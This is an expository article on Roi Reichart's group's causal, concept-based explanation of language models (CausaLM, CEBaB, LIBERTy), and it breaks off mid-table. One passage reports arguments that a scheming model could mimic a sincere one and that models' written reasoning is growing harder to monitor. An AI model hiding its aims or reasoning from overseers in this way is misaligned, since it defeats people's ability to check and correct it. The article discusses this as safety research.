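# Roi Reichart and the causal explanation of language models

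## Who is Roi Reichart, and why does he treat explanation as a causal question?

Roi Reichart is a computer scientist at the Technion – Israel Institute of Technology. He works on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for human language, and much of his group's recent work is about explaining language models. A language model is a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and uses it to compute an output, which may be a label, a score or more text. People can't tell from the numbers why the model produced that output. Reichart's group treats this as a causal question and asks how much the output would change if one property of the text changed and the rest stayed the same. The group calls such a property a concept, meaning something people can name, such as the writer's gender or the quality of the food in a restaurant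 review.

The Technion lists Reichart as a professor in its Faculty of Data and Decision Sciences, where he directs the NLP research group. According to an earlier Technion biography, he joined in July 2013 after a PhD at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and postdoctoral posts at MIT and Cambridge. He is also a co-editor-in-chief of *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL), a leading journal in the field. The association (ACL) lists his term as 2022 to 2026. His earlier research, according to an older Technion profile, dealt with learning from few annotated examples, transfer between languages, and domain adaptation, which means making a model trained on one kind of text work on another. Domain adaptation is closely related to the causal question. A model that has learned a pattern peculiar to its training texts will fail where the pattern no longer holds,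 and correlations in those texts do not show which patterns are peculiar to them.

We know Reichart's views on explanation mostly from papers he wrote with students and colleagues. Bar-Ilan University's *Learning Club talk by Roi Reichart* (2021) presented one of those papers, and its announcement was the paper's abstract.

### Adjectives or politicians?

The group's standard example comes from *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021), which describes a classifier that labels news articles as positive or negative in sentiment. An investigator suspects that adjectives drive the label. But the articles are about politicians, and commentators choose different adjectives for politicians they like and politicians they don't. The paper reproduces a real commentary, full of names and loaded adjectives, on a speech by Donald Trump. If negative labels go together with mentions of one politician,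 that correlation alone cannot show whether the classifier has a political bias or responds only to the adjectives.

In causal inference, a causal graph is a diagram of which variables are assumed to influence which others. Here the politician influences the adjectives, and both influence the text. The text determines the representation, which determines the label. The politician is therefore a confounder, a variable that influences both the concept under study (the adjectives) and the rest of the text, so a plain comparison misstates the adjectives' effect.

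An intervention sets a variable from outside. The notation do(adjectives = none) means that someone forces the writer to use no adjectives, whoever the article is about. This differs from selecting articles that happen to have no adjectives, because those articles will also tend to be about different people. A counterfactual concerns a single text and describes how that same article, about the same politician, would have read with other adjectives.

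The following numbers are invented. A classifier labels 200 articles, half of them about politician A and half about politician B.

| | Harsh adjectives | No harsh adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| About politician A | 80 articles, 72 labelled negative (90%) | 20 articles, 16 labelled negative (80%) |
| About politician B | 20 articles, 4 labelled negative (20%) | 80 articles, 8 labelled negative (10%) |
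| All articles | 100 articles, 76 labelled negative | 100 articles, 24 labelled negative |

The classifier labels harsh articles negative 76% of the time and the other articles negative 24% of the time. This 52-point gap looks like good evidence that the classifier responds to adjectives, as a sentiment classifier should.

An investigator can instead intervene by changing the adjectives in every article while keeping its politician the same. If every article had harsh adjectives, 90 of the 100 articles about A and 20 of the 100 about B would get a negative label, or 55% overall. If no article had them, the counts would be 80 and 10, or 45% overall. The effect of the adjectives is therefore 10 points, and most of the 52-point gap arose because the harsh articles were mostly about A. If the investigator leaves the adjectives alone and changes the politician, the share of negative labels rises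 from 15% when every article is about B to 85% when every article is about A. This classifier is badly biased, which the plain comparison did not show.

The arithmetic assumes that articles in the same cell of the table differ in nothing else that matters to the classifier, which is never quite true of real text. It also assumes a causal graph. The gap between the politicians is 76 points when they are compared directly (88 negative labels against 12) and 70 when adjectives are held fixed. If the politician leads commentators to choose harsh words, 76 is the politician's full effect, including the part that runs through the adjectives. If a third factor, such as the newspaper's leanings, determines both whom an article is about and how harshly it reads, then 76 is inflated and 70 is right. Both cases are consistent with the counts, so a researcher has to assume a graph, and the causal explanation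 may be wrong if the graph is.

### The causal concept effect

The quantity just computed has a name, the causal concept effect or CaCE, and it came from work on images. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined it; the four authors were Yash Goyal, Amir Feder, Uri Shalit and Been Kim. Feder and Shalit were at the Technion, and both later wrote *CausaLM* with Reichart, who was not an author of the 2019 paper. For a classifier f, an image I and a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the definition reads:

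CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

E stands for the average over all the images that some process generates. In the invented example, the value is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Statisticians call this quantity the average treatment effect, which is what a drug trial estimates. The individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) is the corresponding change for one input.

According to Goyal and colleagues, the value depends on the generating process, and pasting a fixed picture of a car into a street scene is a different process from the one that puts cars in real streets. They also require that one concept can be changed without changing the others, which is impossible when two concepts exclude each other.

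Their motivating case is a dataset of pictures in which cars and bicycles often appear together (a correlation of 0.8). A good classifier may still detect bicycles without relying on cars, so editing the cars out would barely change its predictions. Many explanation methods would still produce "car" as a reason for the label "bicycle".

The next experiment used a setting simple enough to check. Each image held one bar, horizontal or vertical, coloured red or green, and a network learned to tell the orientation. In one version of the data the colours were balanced. In the other, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Because the images were generated to order, the colour of any bar could be flipped while everything else stayed the same. With enough training data, the network gave the same answer after the flip even in the unbalanced version, so the causal effect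 of colour was zero in both. TCAV, an established method that scores how strongly a concept is associated with a prediction, gave colour a score of zero on the balanced data and 1.0 on the unbalanced data. This is a toy case with a single rival method, but it shows that a correlational score can be at its maximum for a concept the network ignores.

*CausaLM* applied the measure to text. A text classifier often has more than two classes, so Feder and colleagues add up the absolute changes in probability across them. If the probabilities move from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The sum gives the size of the effect but not its direction.

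The hard part in either medium is carrying out the intervention. Changing a bar's colour is easy, but the text generators of 2020 could not rewrite a political commentary to be about someone else while keeping all other concepts intact. *CausaLM* therefore altered the model's representation instead of the text.

### Information a model holds and information it uses

Probing is another popular way to study language models. A researcher trains a small separate classifier to predict some property, such as which politician an article concerns, from the representations a model produces. If the classifier succeeds, the representations encode that property. But as Calderon and Reichart (2024) point out in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, a model can encode a property without using it to make its predictions.

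A simple example shows why. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, the first measuring how harsh the adjectives are and the second identifying the politician. The sentiment classifier multiplies the first number by one and the second by zero. A probe will recover the politician every time, but changing the politician will never change the label. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and models learn them from general text before anyone chooses the final task, so they probably hold a lot of information that any given task doesn't use.

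*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a related gap in large language models, which can encode the direction of a causal relation but fail to express it in their yes/no answers. Testing whether encoded information affects the output requires an intervention on the text or the representation.

### What explanations are for

In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Reichart and his student Nitay Calderon ask who needs a causal explanation in terms of concepts. They define explaining as extracting insights into some mechanism of an NLP system and communicating them to stakeholders in terms they understand. They sort these stakeholders by four perspectives. The algorithmic perspective covers developers, who want to debug and improve a model. The business perspective covers companies, regulators and customers, who need sound decisions, legal compliance and grounds for trust. The scientific perspective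 covers scientists who use models to learn about people. In one study Calderon and Reichart cite, interpreting a model's representations of Facebook posts pointed to boredom as a risk factor for suicidal ideation. The social perspective covers fairness, ethics and AI safety.

Explanation methods differ in ways that matter to these groups. Some explain a single decision, which a physician needs when treating a patient, while others explain a model's general behaviour, which a scientist usually wants. Some need access to the model's internals, while others need only inputs and outputs, which suits a regulator who must compare several companies' models. Methods also differ in whether the explanation comes after the prediction or forms part of it, in the mechanism they explain, in how they present the result, and in whether they rest on causal inference. Calderon and Reichart consider causality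 essential wherever people act on an explanation, because a plausible explanation that misdescribes what drove the output can lead to a harmful decision. Gat, Calderon, Reichart and colleagues make a stronger claim in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (2023), where they call causal explanations "essential to ensure safety and establish trust".

Concepts are useful partly because they make explanations easier to read. People can understand a heat map over the pixels of a photograph at a glance, but not a score for every word of a long document, and there is no obvious way to combine such scores across thousands of documents. The effect of a concept, such as the writer's gender, on the decision is one number that means the same thing for one document as for all of them.

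To see which explanation methods people use, Calderon and Reichart collected 14,676 papers through the search service Semantic Scholar. They used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to read the titles and abstracts, keep the 2,009 relevant papers, and label each by field, type of method and properties. One of the two researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with over 90% of the labels on every property. Papers explaining internal components were five times as common within NLP as outside it. Among papers from 2023 and 2024 that used large language models, 15.2% of those in NLP did mechanistic interpretability, which takes networks apart into neurons and circuits, compared with 2.6% in other fields. Calderon and Reichart conclude that people who do not develop NLP systems care less about model internals.

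The counts only partly support that. They show which methods researchers used, and Calderon and Reichart say that researchers outside NLP often pick a method because a convenient software package exists. Causal methods do no better by the same measure, appearing in 5.2% of the NLP papers and 1.9% of those outside, and concept-level methods appear in about 2%. Calderon and Reichart attribute the shortage of concept-level methods to too little research and development by the NLP community, and call for more. They may well be right, but low use of mechanistic methods could have the same cause. The argument from reading effort seems to me the better support for concept-level explanation, since it does not depend on which methods are popular.

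The group still holds this position. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) call mechanistic interpretability a valuable low-level science but "often misaligned with the explanations stakeholders need". They acknowledge that mechanistic researchers also draw causal graphs, with attention heads and neurons as the variables. So both sides want causal explanations but disagree about which variables to include.

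Researchers who work on the safety of advanced AI have a strong reason to want internal explanations, because some hypotheses about a model predict the same outward behaviour. Leo Gao of OpenAI's interpretability team makes this argument in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), written in a personal capacity. A model that is scheming, meaning that it behaves well now to pursue some other aim later, may give the same answers as a sincere one, in which case comparing outputs can't distinguish them. Gao likens behavioural testing to hunting a software bug by printing out a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger. Gao adds that future systems will differ from present ones, and that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail.

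Evidence from the past year has strengthened the point. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that models' outputs and written reasoning may become a poorer guide to their processing as more of it goes unwritten. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

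Measuring concept effects from outputs does not answer this worry, because an investigator has to think of a concept before varying it, and a hidden aim is not a property of the input text. The 2026 method of Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues removes the first limit by having the explained model propose the concepts. But the same model also annotates the texts and writes the counterfactual versions, so the method assumes the model is acting in good faith, which is what the safety researcher wants to test. Calderon and Reichart's finding, however, was about people who do not build models. Safety researchers inside AI companies count as developers, and the survey found plenty of interest in internals among developers, so the two positions conflict less than they first appear to.

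Some people also doubt that full mechanistic understanding is possible. One reader replied to Gao that being certain of any answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The large laboratories have partly moved away from the goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for problems it could solve directly, and Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic. Neither team has switched to estimating concept effects as Reichart does, and Anthropic's is putting more effort into monitors that inspect a model's internal activations.

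## How does CausaLM make a model forget a concept, and is the result a counterfactual?

In 2020, text generators were not good enough to change one concept in a text, though Reichart's group has since used large language models to do this. The alternative was to have people rewrite the text by hand, which Feder and colleagues considered too slow and expensive for large datasets. Some properties, such as a doctor's writing style, are hard to change even by hand. *CausaLM* instead trains a second copy of the language model to produce representations without the concept. It then estimates the concept's effect by comparing a classifier that uses the original model with one that uses the copy. Feder and colleagues call the copy's output a counterfactual representation, though it differs from a true counterfactual in ways that affect how far the estimates can be trusted.

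### Training a copy to forget

The experiments used BERT, a language model from Google with 110 million parameters. Google trained it to fill in masked words and to tell whether one sentence follows another. To build a sentiment classifier, a researcher normally adds a small output layer and trains it on labelled examples. *CausaLM* inserts an extra round of training before that step. The copy continues with BERT's two original tasks and takes on two more. One is to predict a control concept, meaning a possible confounder that the representation should keep. The other is to predict the treated concept, whose effect the researcher wants to know, and this task counts negatively. Training drives down the following loss:

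L = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Lᵢ(masked words) + Lᵢ(next sentence) + Lᵢ(control concept) − λ · Lᵢ(treated concept) ]

Each term is the error on one task for text i, and n is the number of texts. λ sets how strongly the training pushes towards forgetting, and the experiments used λ = 1.

Taken literally, the minus sign would reward the predictor for getting the treated concept wrong, and the representation could still contain the concept. Gradient reversal, a technique borrowed from domain adaptation, prevents this. The predictor's parameters change to make it better at detecting the concept. But when the correction signal (the gradient) passes back into BERT, an extra layer multiplies it by −λ, so BERT's parameters move in the direction that makes detection harder. If training succeeds, even a predictor that has kept improving can do little better than guess.

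For adjectives, the forgetting task masks every adjective in a text along with an equal number of other words, and the predictor has to identify which masked words were adjectives. The control task is to label the part of speech of the remaining words. For gender, the forgetting task is to identify the gender of the person in the sentence, and the control task is to identify the person's race. These two tasks are reversed when the concept to forget is race.

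### From two classifiers to one number

The researcher then trains one classifier on the original representations and another on the copy's, and runs both on the same unedited test texts. The estimate is called the textual representation-based average treatment effect, or TReATE:

TReATE = (1/|I|) Σᵢ ‖ z′(xᵢ) − z(xᵢ) ‖₁

I is the set of test texts, z(xᵢ) is the list of class probabilities from the original classifier for text xᵢ, and z′(xᵢ) is the list from the classifier built on the copy. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences across the classes, as with CaCE. With two classes, a TReATE of 0.4 means each probability moves by 0.2 on average.

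The paper's formal definition of TReATE averages the changes in predicted probabilities before taking absolute values, but its working estimator takes absolute values first. Suppose the probability of a positive label rises by 0.1 for one review and falls by 0.1 for another. The average change is zero, but the estimate is 0.2, because it adds the absolute changes for both labels, positive and negative, before averaging across reviews. Random disagreement between the two classifiers therefore does not cancel out over many texts.

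### Tests with a known answer

To check the method, Feder and colleagues needed texts for which they could make real counterfactuals. For adjectives, they took product and film reviews and deleted every word that an automatic tagger marked as an adjective, so "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". For gender and race, they generated 33,738 sentences from 42 templates, and the classifier was used to predict the mood each sentence conveyed. For example, changing the gender in "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" gives a sentence about Dan, and changing the race gives one about Nia. The true effect of a concept is the average absolute change in the original classifier's output between a text and its counterpart.

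Each dataset came in three versions, in which the correlation between concept and label was almost zero, mild, or strong. In the strong version for gender, 90% of the joyful sentences had women's names, compared with 10% of the other sentences. The table compares the true effect with three estimates. The plain comparison is the difference in average output between texts that have the concept and texts that don't. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) is another method for removing a concept.

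| Concept | Correlation with label | True effect | *CausaLM* | Plain comparison | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | almost none | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | not tested |
| Adjectives | mild | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | not tested |
| Adjectives | strong | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | not tested |
| Gender | almost none | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender | mild | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
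| Gender | strong | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race | almost none | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race | mild | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race | strong | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

No *CausaLM* estimate is off by more than 0.039, which is a good result for a method that uses no counterfactual texts. The relative errors are larger where the effect is small. On the balanced race data the estimate is more than three times the true value, and on the balanced gender data it is about 45% too high. The estimated effect of race is also slightly lower in the mild version than in the balanced one, although the true effect is nearly twice as large. An auditor could rely on these estimates to distinguish a large bias from a small one, but not to determine whether a small bias exists.

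Both other methods do much worse, though neither is compared quite fairly. The plain comparison averages before taking absolute values, so opposite changes cancel. For example, deleting "lovely" makes a good review look less positive and deleting "awful" makes a bad one look less negative, and the true effect counts both. INLP worked on a single summary vector per text with its own default classifier, while *CausaLM*'s classifiers also used the representations of individual words. Some of INLP's 0.591 may therefore come from the difference in classifiers. Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP also does worse because it has no control concept and may delete related information along with its target.

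The fourth concept was the topic of a review, which an algorithm inferred from word frequencies. Removing a review's topic would leave it unreadable, so there was no true effect to compare the estimates with. The estimates were still sensible, since forgetting the topic most typical of book reviews changed the output most for book reviews, by 0.656 in the strongly correlated version, compared with 0.181 or less for the other four product categories.

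Topics also gave the largest gain in a separate test of whether forgetting removes bias. Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on the strongly correlated data and tested them on balanced data, where a learned shortcut no longer works. Accuracy rose from 0.584 with the original BERT to 0.742 with the copy that had forgotten the topic. A copy with the extra training but no forgetting scored 0.564, so more training on the same texts does not explain the gain. For adjectives, gender and race, accuracy improved by 4 to 5 points. This test requires only sentiment or mood labels, so it is valid for topics even though their true causal effect is unknown.

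### Forgetting a gender is different from changing it

*CausaLM* can remove a concept but cannot give it another value. Removal is the right comparison for adjectives, since a review can be written without them. But an English sentence about Sara can hardly be written without gender, and the natural question is what the classifier would do if Sara were Dan. Feder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and reply that their estimates for gender and race were still close to the truth.

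That reply depends on the particular tests, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives joy a probability of 0.7 for Sara's sentence and 0.5 for Dan's. Switching the gender then has an effect of 0.4, counting the change in both classes. A copy that has completely forgotten gender must give both sentences the same answer. If that answer is 0.6, each sentence contributes 0.2 to TReATE, which is half the true effect. If it is 0.3, the sentences contribute 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.6, well above the true effect. In general, when both sentences count equally, the estimate under perfect forgetting is at least half the switching effect, but that effect sets no upper limit on it. The close match for strongly biased race data, 0.332 against 0.345, is therefore an empirical finding about that dataset and might not hold on another.

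### Two classifiers instead of one

TReATE compares the model being explained, a classifier built on the original BERT, with a classifier trained separately on different representations. Two such classifiers would disagree somewhat even if neither had forgotten anything, and TReATE counts that disagreement as an effect of the concept. This could be why the estimates in the table are too high when the true effect is near zero and slightly too low when it is large.

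Feder and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They define a control measurement, TReATE(O, MLM), which compares the original BERT (O) with a copy that had the extra training on masked words (MLM) but no forgetting task. It would show how much of an estimate comes from retraining alone, but the paper's results tables give no figures for it. In a footnote, they report very similar results when the extra-trained copy replaces the original BERT as the baseline. That suggests the extra training matters little, but the comparison still involves two separately trained classifiers.

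The confidence intervals reflect variation between test texts, so they don't measure how much the estimates would vary between training runs. That would require several runs, and the paper lists a single random seed. On the balanced race data, the interval for the estimate runs from 0.038 to 0.054, well above the true value of 0.014, so the choice of test sentences does not explain the excess.

### The graph has to come from somewhere

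The method preserves only the control concepts that the researcher names, and the researcher needs a causal graph to choose them. If the graph omits a confounder, the copy may forget that too, and the estimate will include its effect. Some graphs rule out the intervention. Feder and colleagues give the example of a clinical note whose text depends on what the doctor recommends. If several conditions, including depression, lead to the recommendation, then forgetting depression also alters the recommendation, and the estimate mixes depression's direct effect with its indirect one. If depression alone determines the recommendation and the recommendation alone determines the text, no method can separate the two.

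CausaLM argues that other explanation methods make the same kind of assumption without stating it, and that a stated assumption can be tested. One test added a second control topic for film reviews. The estimate fell from 0.207 to 0.190 on balanced data and barely changed on strongly correlated data (0.605 to 0.607). This is reassuring about that one topic. It can't rule out a confounder that nobody thought of, but neither can causal inference from observational data in general.

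### Has the concept really gone?

Adversarial training, which sets a predictor against the model it reads, had a mixed reputation before *CausaLM*. Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2018 that a new classifier could still recover information about a text's author that the training was supposed to remove. Feder and colleagues reply that their forgetting takes place before any training on the final task, so the two objectives do not conflict directly. But this does not show that the concept is gone. Stronger evidence comes from the new classifiers they trained to predict the treated concept from the copy's representations. Accuracy fell from close to 100% in some cases to only slightly above chance for gender, while accuracy on the control concepts dropped by just 2 to 10 points. They present this as a sanity check, since it measures what one kind of classifier can extract and not everything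 the representation contains.

Even that check has a weakness, which Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) examined in general terms in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. The paper critiques INLP and adversarial training carried out jointly with the main task. INLP trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, which yields a direction w in the space of representations. It then removes each representation's component along w, replacing z with z − (w·z)w if w has length one, and repeats with a new classifier.

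The direction w may be wrong. Suppose a representation has two numbers, profession and gender, and a fair classifier uses only the first. Two people have the same profession value, 1, and gender values of 2 and −2. If the gender detector learns the direction (0, 1), projection turns both people into (1, 0), which removes gender as intended. But if profession and gender are correlated in the training data, the detector may learn a slanted direction such as (0.6, 0.8). Projection then turns (1, 2) into (−0.32, 0.24) and (1, −2) into (1.6, −1.2). The profession values now have opposite signs only because the two people differ in gender, so the classifier is no longer fair.

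Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the gender number alone would identify everyone's gender correctly. Standard training maximizes the margin between two groups, and a correlated feature can widen the margin for the hardest cases. They also prove that enough rounds of projection can erase the whole representation. On real and synthetic data, INLP removed more of the useful information as the correlation grew, until the main classifier was guessing at random. On most datasets, the adversarial methods left about as much concept information as an ordinary classifier contains.

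The projection argument does not apply to *CausaLM* because it does not use projection. Like projection methods, though, it relies on a concept predictor, which may use correlated features as well as the concept itself. The control task offers some protection because training penalises the model for losing any correlated feature the researcher has named.

LEACE, a later erasure method, changes each representation as little as possible while making the average representation the same for texts with and without the concept. Once the averages are equal, the best-fitting linear predictor of the concept ignores the representation, so INLP's repeated rounds are unnecessary. This guarantee covers only linear predictors. Suppose a representation has two numbers, and the concept is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally common. Both averages are (0, 0), but the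 product of the two numbers is 1 whenever the concept is present and −1 whenever it is absent. The later layers of a neural network are nonlinear and can compute functions like this product. LEACE also doesn't protect correlated concepts, because equalising the averages removes whatever part of them is linearly related to the target.

### Editing a model without retraining it

Unlike *CausaLM*, most work on altered representations leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A researcher changes the representation partway through the network, lets the remaining layers run, and observes the output. This avoids the problem of two classifiers, but the remaining layers receive inputs they weren't trained on.

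Canby, Davies and colleagues measured how well such edits work in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). BERT had to fill in the verb in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the singular subject "boy" requires "locks". The edits were supposed to change the number (singular or plural) of the subject without changing the number of the nearby noun "keys". Completeness (C) measures how fully an edit changes the target property, and selectivity (S) measures how little it changes the other property. Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S). An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is zero.

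No method was reliable in every layer, and all of them showed a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity. Methods that erase a property, such as INLP, were far less reliable than methods that switch it to another value. This strengthens the objection that *CausaLM* can only remove concepts, although Canby and colleagues did not test *CausaLM*. Their measurements also depend on probes. They trained the measuring probes on separate data in which the two properties were independent, to guard against the fault Kumar and colleagues identified.

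Canby and colleagues also defend the wider approach against its critics. They argue that earlier studies showed a model could recover an erased concept after further training, whereas an explanation concerns what the existing model does without that concept. This defence works for edits to a fixed model but not for *CausaLM*, which trains a new classifier on the altered representations. That classifier could learn to use any information left about the concept.

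*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of editing methods push representations outside the range the model normally produces. Some of these departures are harmless, while others change the model's behaviour in ways that reveal little about how it normally works. A modified training objective for the edits improved results on synthetic tasks. *CausaLM* is less prone to this problem because its second classifier learns from the altered representations. But retraining produces a different model from the one to be explained. Editing a fixed model avoids this, though it may give the model abnormal inputs.

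Neither approach shows a reader what has changed, since an altered representation is only a list of numbers. Researchers have found ways to convert such representations back into sentences, so a reader can see which words the edit affected. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does something similar for models that generate text. A language model picks each word by combining its scores for the possible words with random noise. The method works out noise that is consistent with the sentence the model produced, edits the model, and generates again with the same noise. The new sentence is what the edited model would have produced on that occasion. This is a counterfactual in the strict sense, but about an edit to the model. The method does not establish that the edit changed only the intended concept, although a reader can now look for side effects in the text.

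## How can an explanation be checked against a known effect?

Feder and colleagues could check *CausaLM* against true effects because a program can delete adjectives, or replace Sara with Dan in a template. No similar rule can change the food quality described in a real restaurant review. Reichart's group has since tried three ways to find the true effect of concepts like food quality. In 2022 it had people write the counterfactual texts, in 2023 it had a language model write them, and in 2026 it specified the whole process that generates the texts. The ranking of explanation methods changed across these studies, and in the 2026 work the group disputes what the 2022 test measured.

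### People rewrite restaurant reviews

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration with Stanford, started from 2,299 reviews on the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote them to change one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep the rest the same, which brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each aspect of every text as positive, negative or unmentioned, and five rated the text overall from one to five stars.

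In the paper's toy example, the original is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", with four stars. Changing the food to negative gives "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", with two. These texts form an edit pair because they differ in only one aspect label. The effect of such a change on a classifier's output for one text is the individual causal concept effect:

ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

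Here x is the original review, f(x) is the list of probabilities the classifier assigns to the ratings, C is the aspect that changes from c to c′, and u is everything else that led to the review. Abraham and colleagues estimate ICaCE by subtracting the classifier's output on the original from its output on the edited version. An explanation method has to predict this difference without seeing the edited version. The method's error is the average distance between the predicted and measured differences across edit pairs.

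The paper uses three distances to compare the predicted effect with the measured one. Suppose the output of a three-class classifier changes from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so the measured effect is (0.5, −0.1, −0.4), and a method predicts (0.3, −0.1, −0.2). The cosine distance, which compares only directions, is 0.01, which is almost perfect. The difference in length, which ignores direction, is 0.27 because the predicted effect is too small. The Euclidean distance, which reflects both direction and length, is 0.28.

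Changing a review's description of the food from negative to positive raised human ratings by 1.84 stars on average and a fine-tuned BERT's predicted ratings by 1.90. The same change for service raised human ratings by 0.98 stars and BERT's by 1.42. An explanation of BERT should reproduce BERT's figure, even when it differs from the human one.

Abraham and colleagues used a crude form of matching as a baseline. To estimate the effect of making the food bad in the lobster review, it picks any other review with bad food, good ambiance, bad service and no mention of noise, and treats that as the edited version. The other review may describe a burger bar and be written in a different style. Yet the baseline beat or tied every published method. INLP tied with it on direction. *CausaLM*, which Feder and Reichart had published a year earlier, did not match it on any of the three distances.

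One reason is that *CausaLM* can only remove a concept and takes no account of which way it changes, so its estimate is the same whether the food goes from bad to good or from bad to unmentioned. Those changes raise the human ratings by 1.84 and 1.37 stars. The baseline uses the target value and predicted labels for the other aspects. But INLP uses neither and still tied on direction, so Abraham and colleagues suggest a second reason, which is that *CausaLM* trains a new model while INLP and the baseline both run the original.

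### A language model writes the counterfactual

By 2023, ChatGPT could write the kind of edits that crowdworkers had written for CEBaB. Gat and colleagues prompted it to change one aspect of a review while keeping the confounding aspects fixed, then ran the explained model on the edited review. Averaged over five explained models and the three distances, the error on CEBaB was 0.32 with instructions alone and 0.30 with three worked examples. T5, a much smaller model trained on CEBaB's human edits, had an error of 0.28. The error was 0.58 for the 2022 baseline and 0.66 for choosing a random review with the right value of the changed aspect.

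Calling a large model for every explanation is slow and expensive, and matching can be up to 1,000 times faster, so Gat and colleagues also used ChatGPT to train a better matching method. The method turns each review into a vector and picks the candidate whose vector is closest. Training moves a review's vector closer to ChatGPT's counterfactuals and to real reviews with the right aspect labels, and away from faulty edits, such as one that drops the ambiance when only the service should change. The error fell to 0.52, and averaging over the ten best matches reduced it to 0.46. When the researchers added the human-written counterfactuals to the candidates, the error dropped to 0.09. This shows that the method can pick out a good match, but ordinary collections of reviews rarely contain one.

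The 2023 paper also proposes order-faithfulness, a standard that is easier to meet than accuracy. An explanation method is order-faithful if, on average, it scores one change higher than another exactly when the first has the larger causal concept effect. This can be enough for someone auditing a hiring model, who may only need to know whether gender matters more than experience.

Gat and colleagues prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. They also prove that methods using only the texts, the model's outputs and the values of the concept in question are not. For any process that generates texts, one can add a hidden confounder and choose another model so that such a method receives the same data but the true order of two effects is reversed. The method gives the same ranking in both cases, so it must be wrong in one.

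The first part depends on the paper's definition of an approximate counterfactual, which requires the model's output on it to equal the output on the true counterfactual plus an error that averages zero. The average estimate then equals the true effect, so the order is correct. The theorem doesn't establish that the errors average zero for ChatGPT's edits or for anyone's matches, which has to be tested empirically.

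Gat and colleagues identified a case where the assumption might fail. In their medical example, a bad cough can cause a sore throat, so the sore throat is a mediator, a variable through which part of the cough's effect passes. When they asked GPT-4 to make the cough milder, it sometimes made the sore throat milder too and sometimes left it unchanged. They warned that a language model may get the probability of this second change wrong, and called for harder benchmarks to show where generated counterfactuals fail.

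### Specifying the process that generates the texts

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built such a benchmark, *LIBERTy*. They object that CEBaB's reviews are short, that its causal graph has only four concepts, and that an edited review is one person's guess at what the diner would have written. LIBERTy replaces the guess with a structural causal model, a set of equations that define each concept's value by its causes and random noise.

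One of its three tasks is to rate job applicants from a personal statement. The equation for education is:

education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise

The program rounds the result to a whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Suppose an applicant is a Black woman aged 33 to 44. Her codes are 0 for race, 1 for age and 0 for gender, and the noise is 0.8. The result is 1.2, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. To find the counterfactual for gender, the program changes the gender code to 1 (male) and keeps the noise at 0.8. The result is now 1.6, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. The extra education may then change the applicant's work experience, certificates and other concepts.

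OpenAI's GPT-4o then writes a statement from the full list of values, a persona (such as an anecdote about the applicant's family), and a narrative template taken from a real personal statement. For the counterfactual, it gets the new values with the same persona and template. It runs at temperature zero, always choosing the most probable next word, so generation adds no unrecorded randomness. The result is a structural counterfactual because only the changed concept and whatever it causes differ between the two sets of inputs.

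The other tasks are to diagnose migraine, sinusitis or influenza from a forum post and to predict from an interview whether a nurse will experience workplace violence. Each test set has roughly 900 to 1,300 pairs of texts, and the texts average over 300 words. Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model on the tasks, and only prompted Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o.

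They also turned order-faithfulness into a score. For one text and two concept changes, they check whether the explanation agrees with the true effects about which change raises each class's probability more. The score is the share of agreements, so 1 is perfect. The table shows the results beside the 2023 errors on CEBaB. The columns are not directly comparable, partly because the CEBaB figures use one match per text and LIBERTy's use three.

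| Method | Error on CEBaB (2023) | Error on LIBERTy | Order-faithfulness on LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|---|
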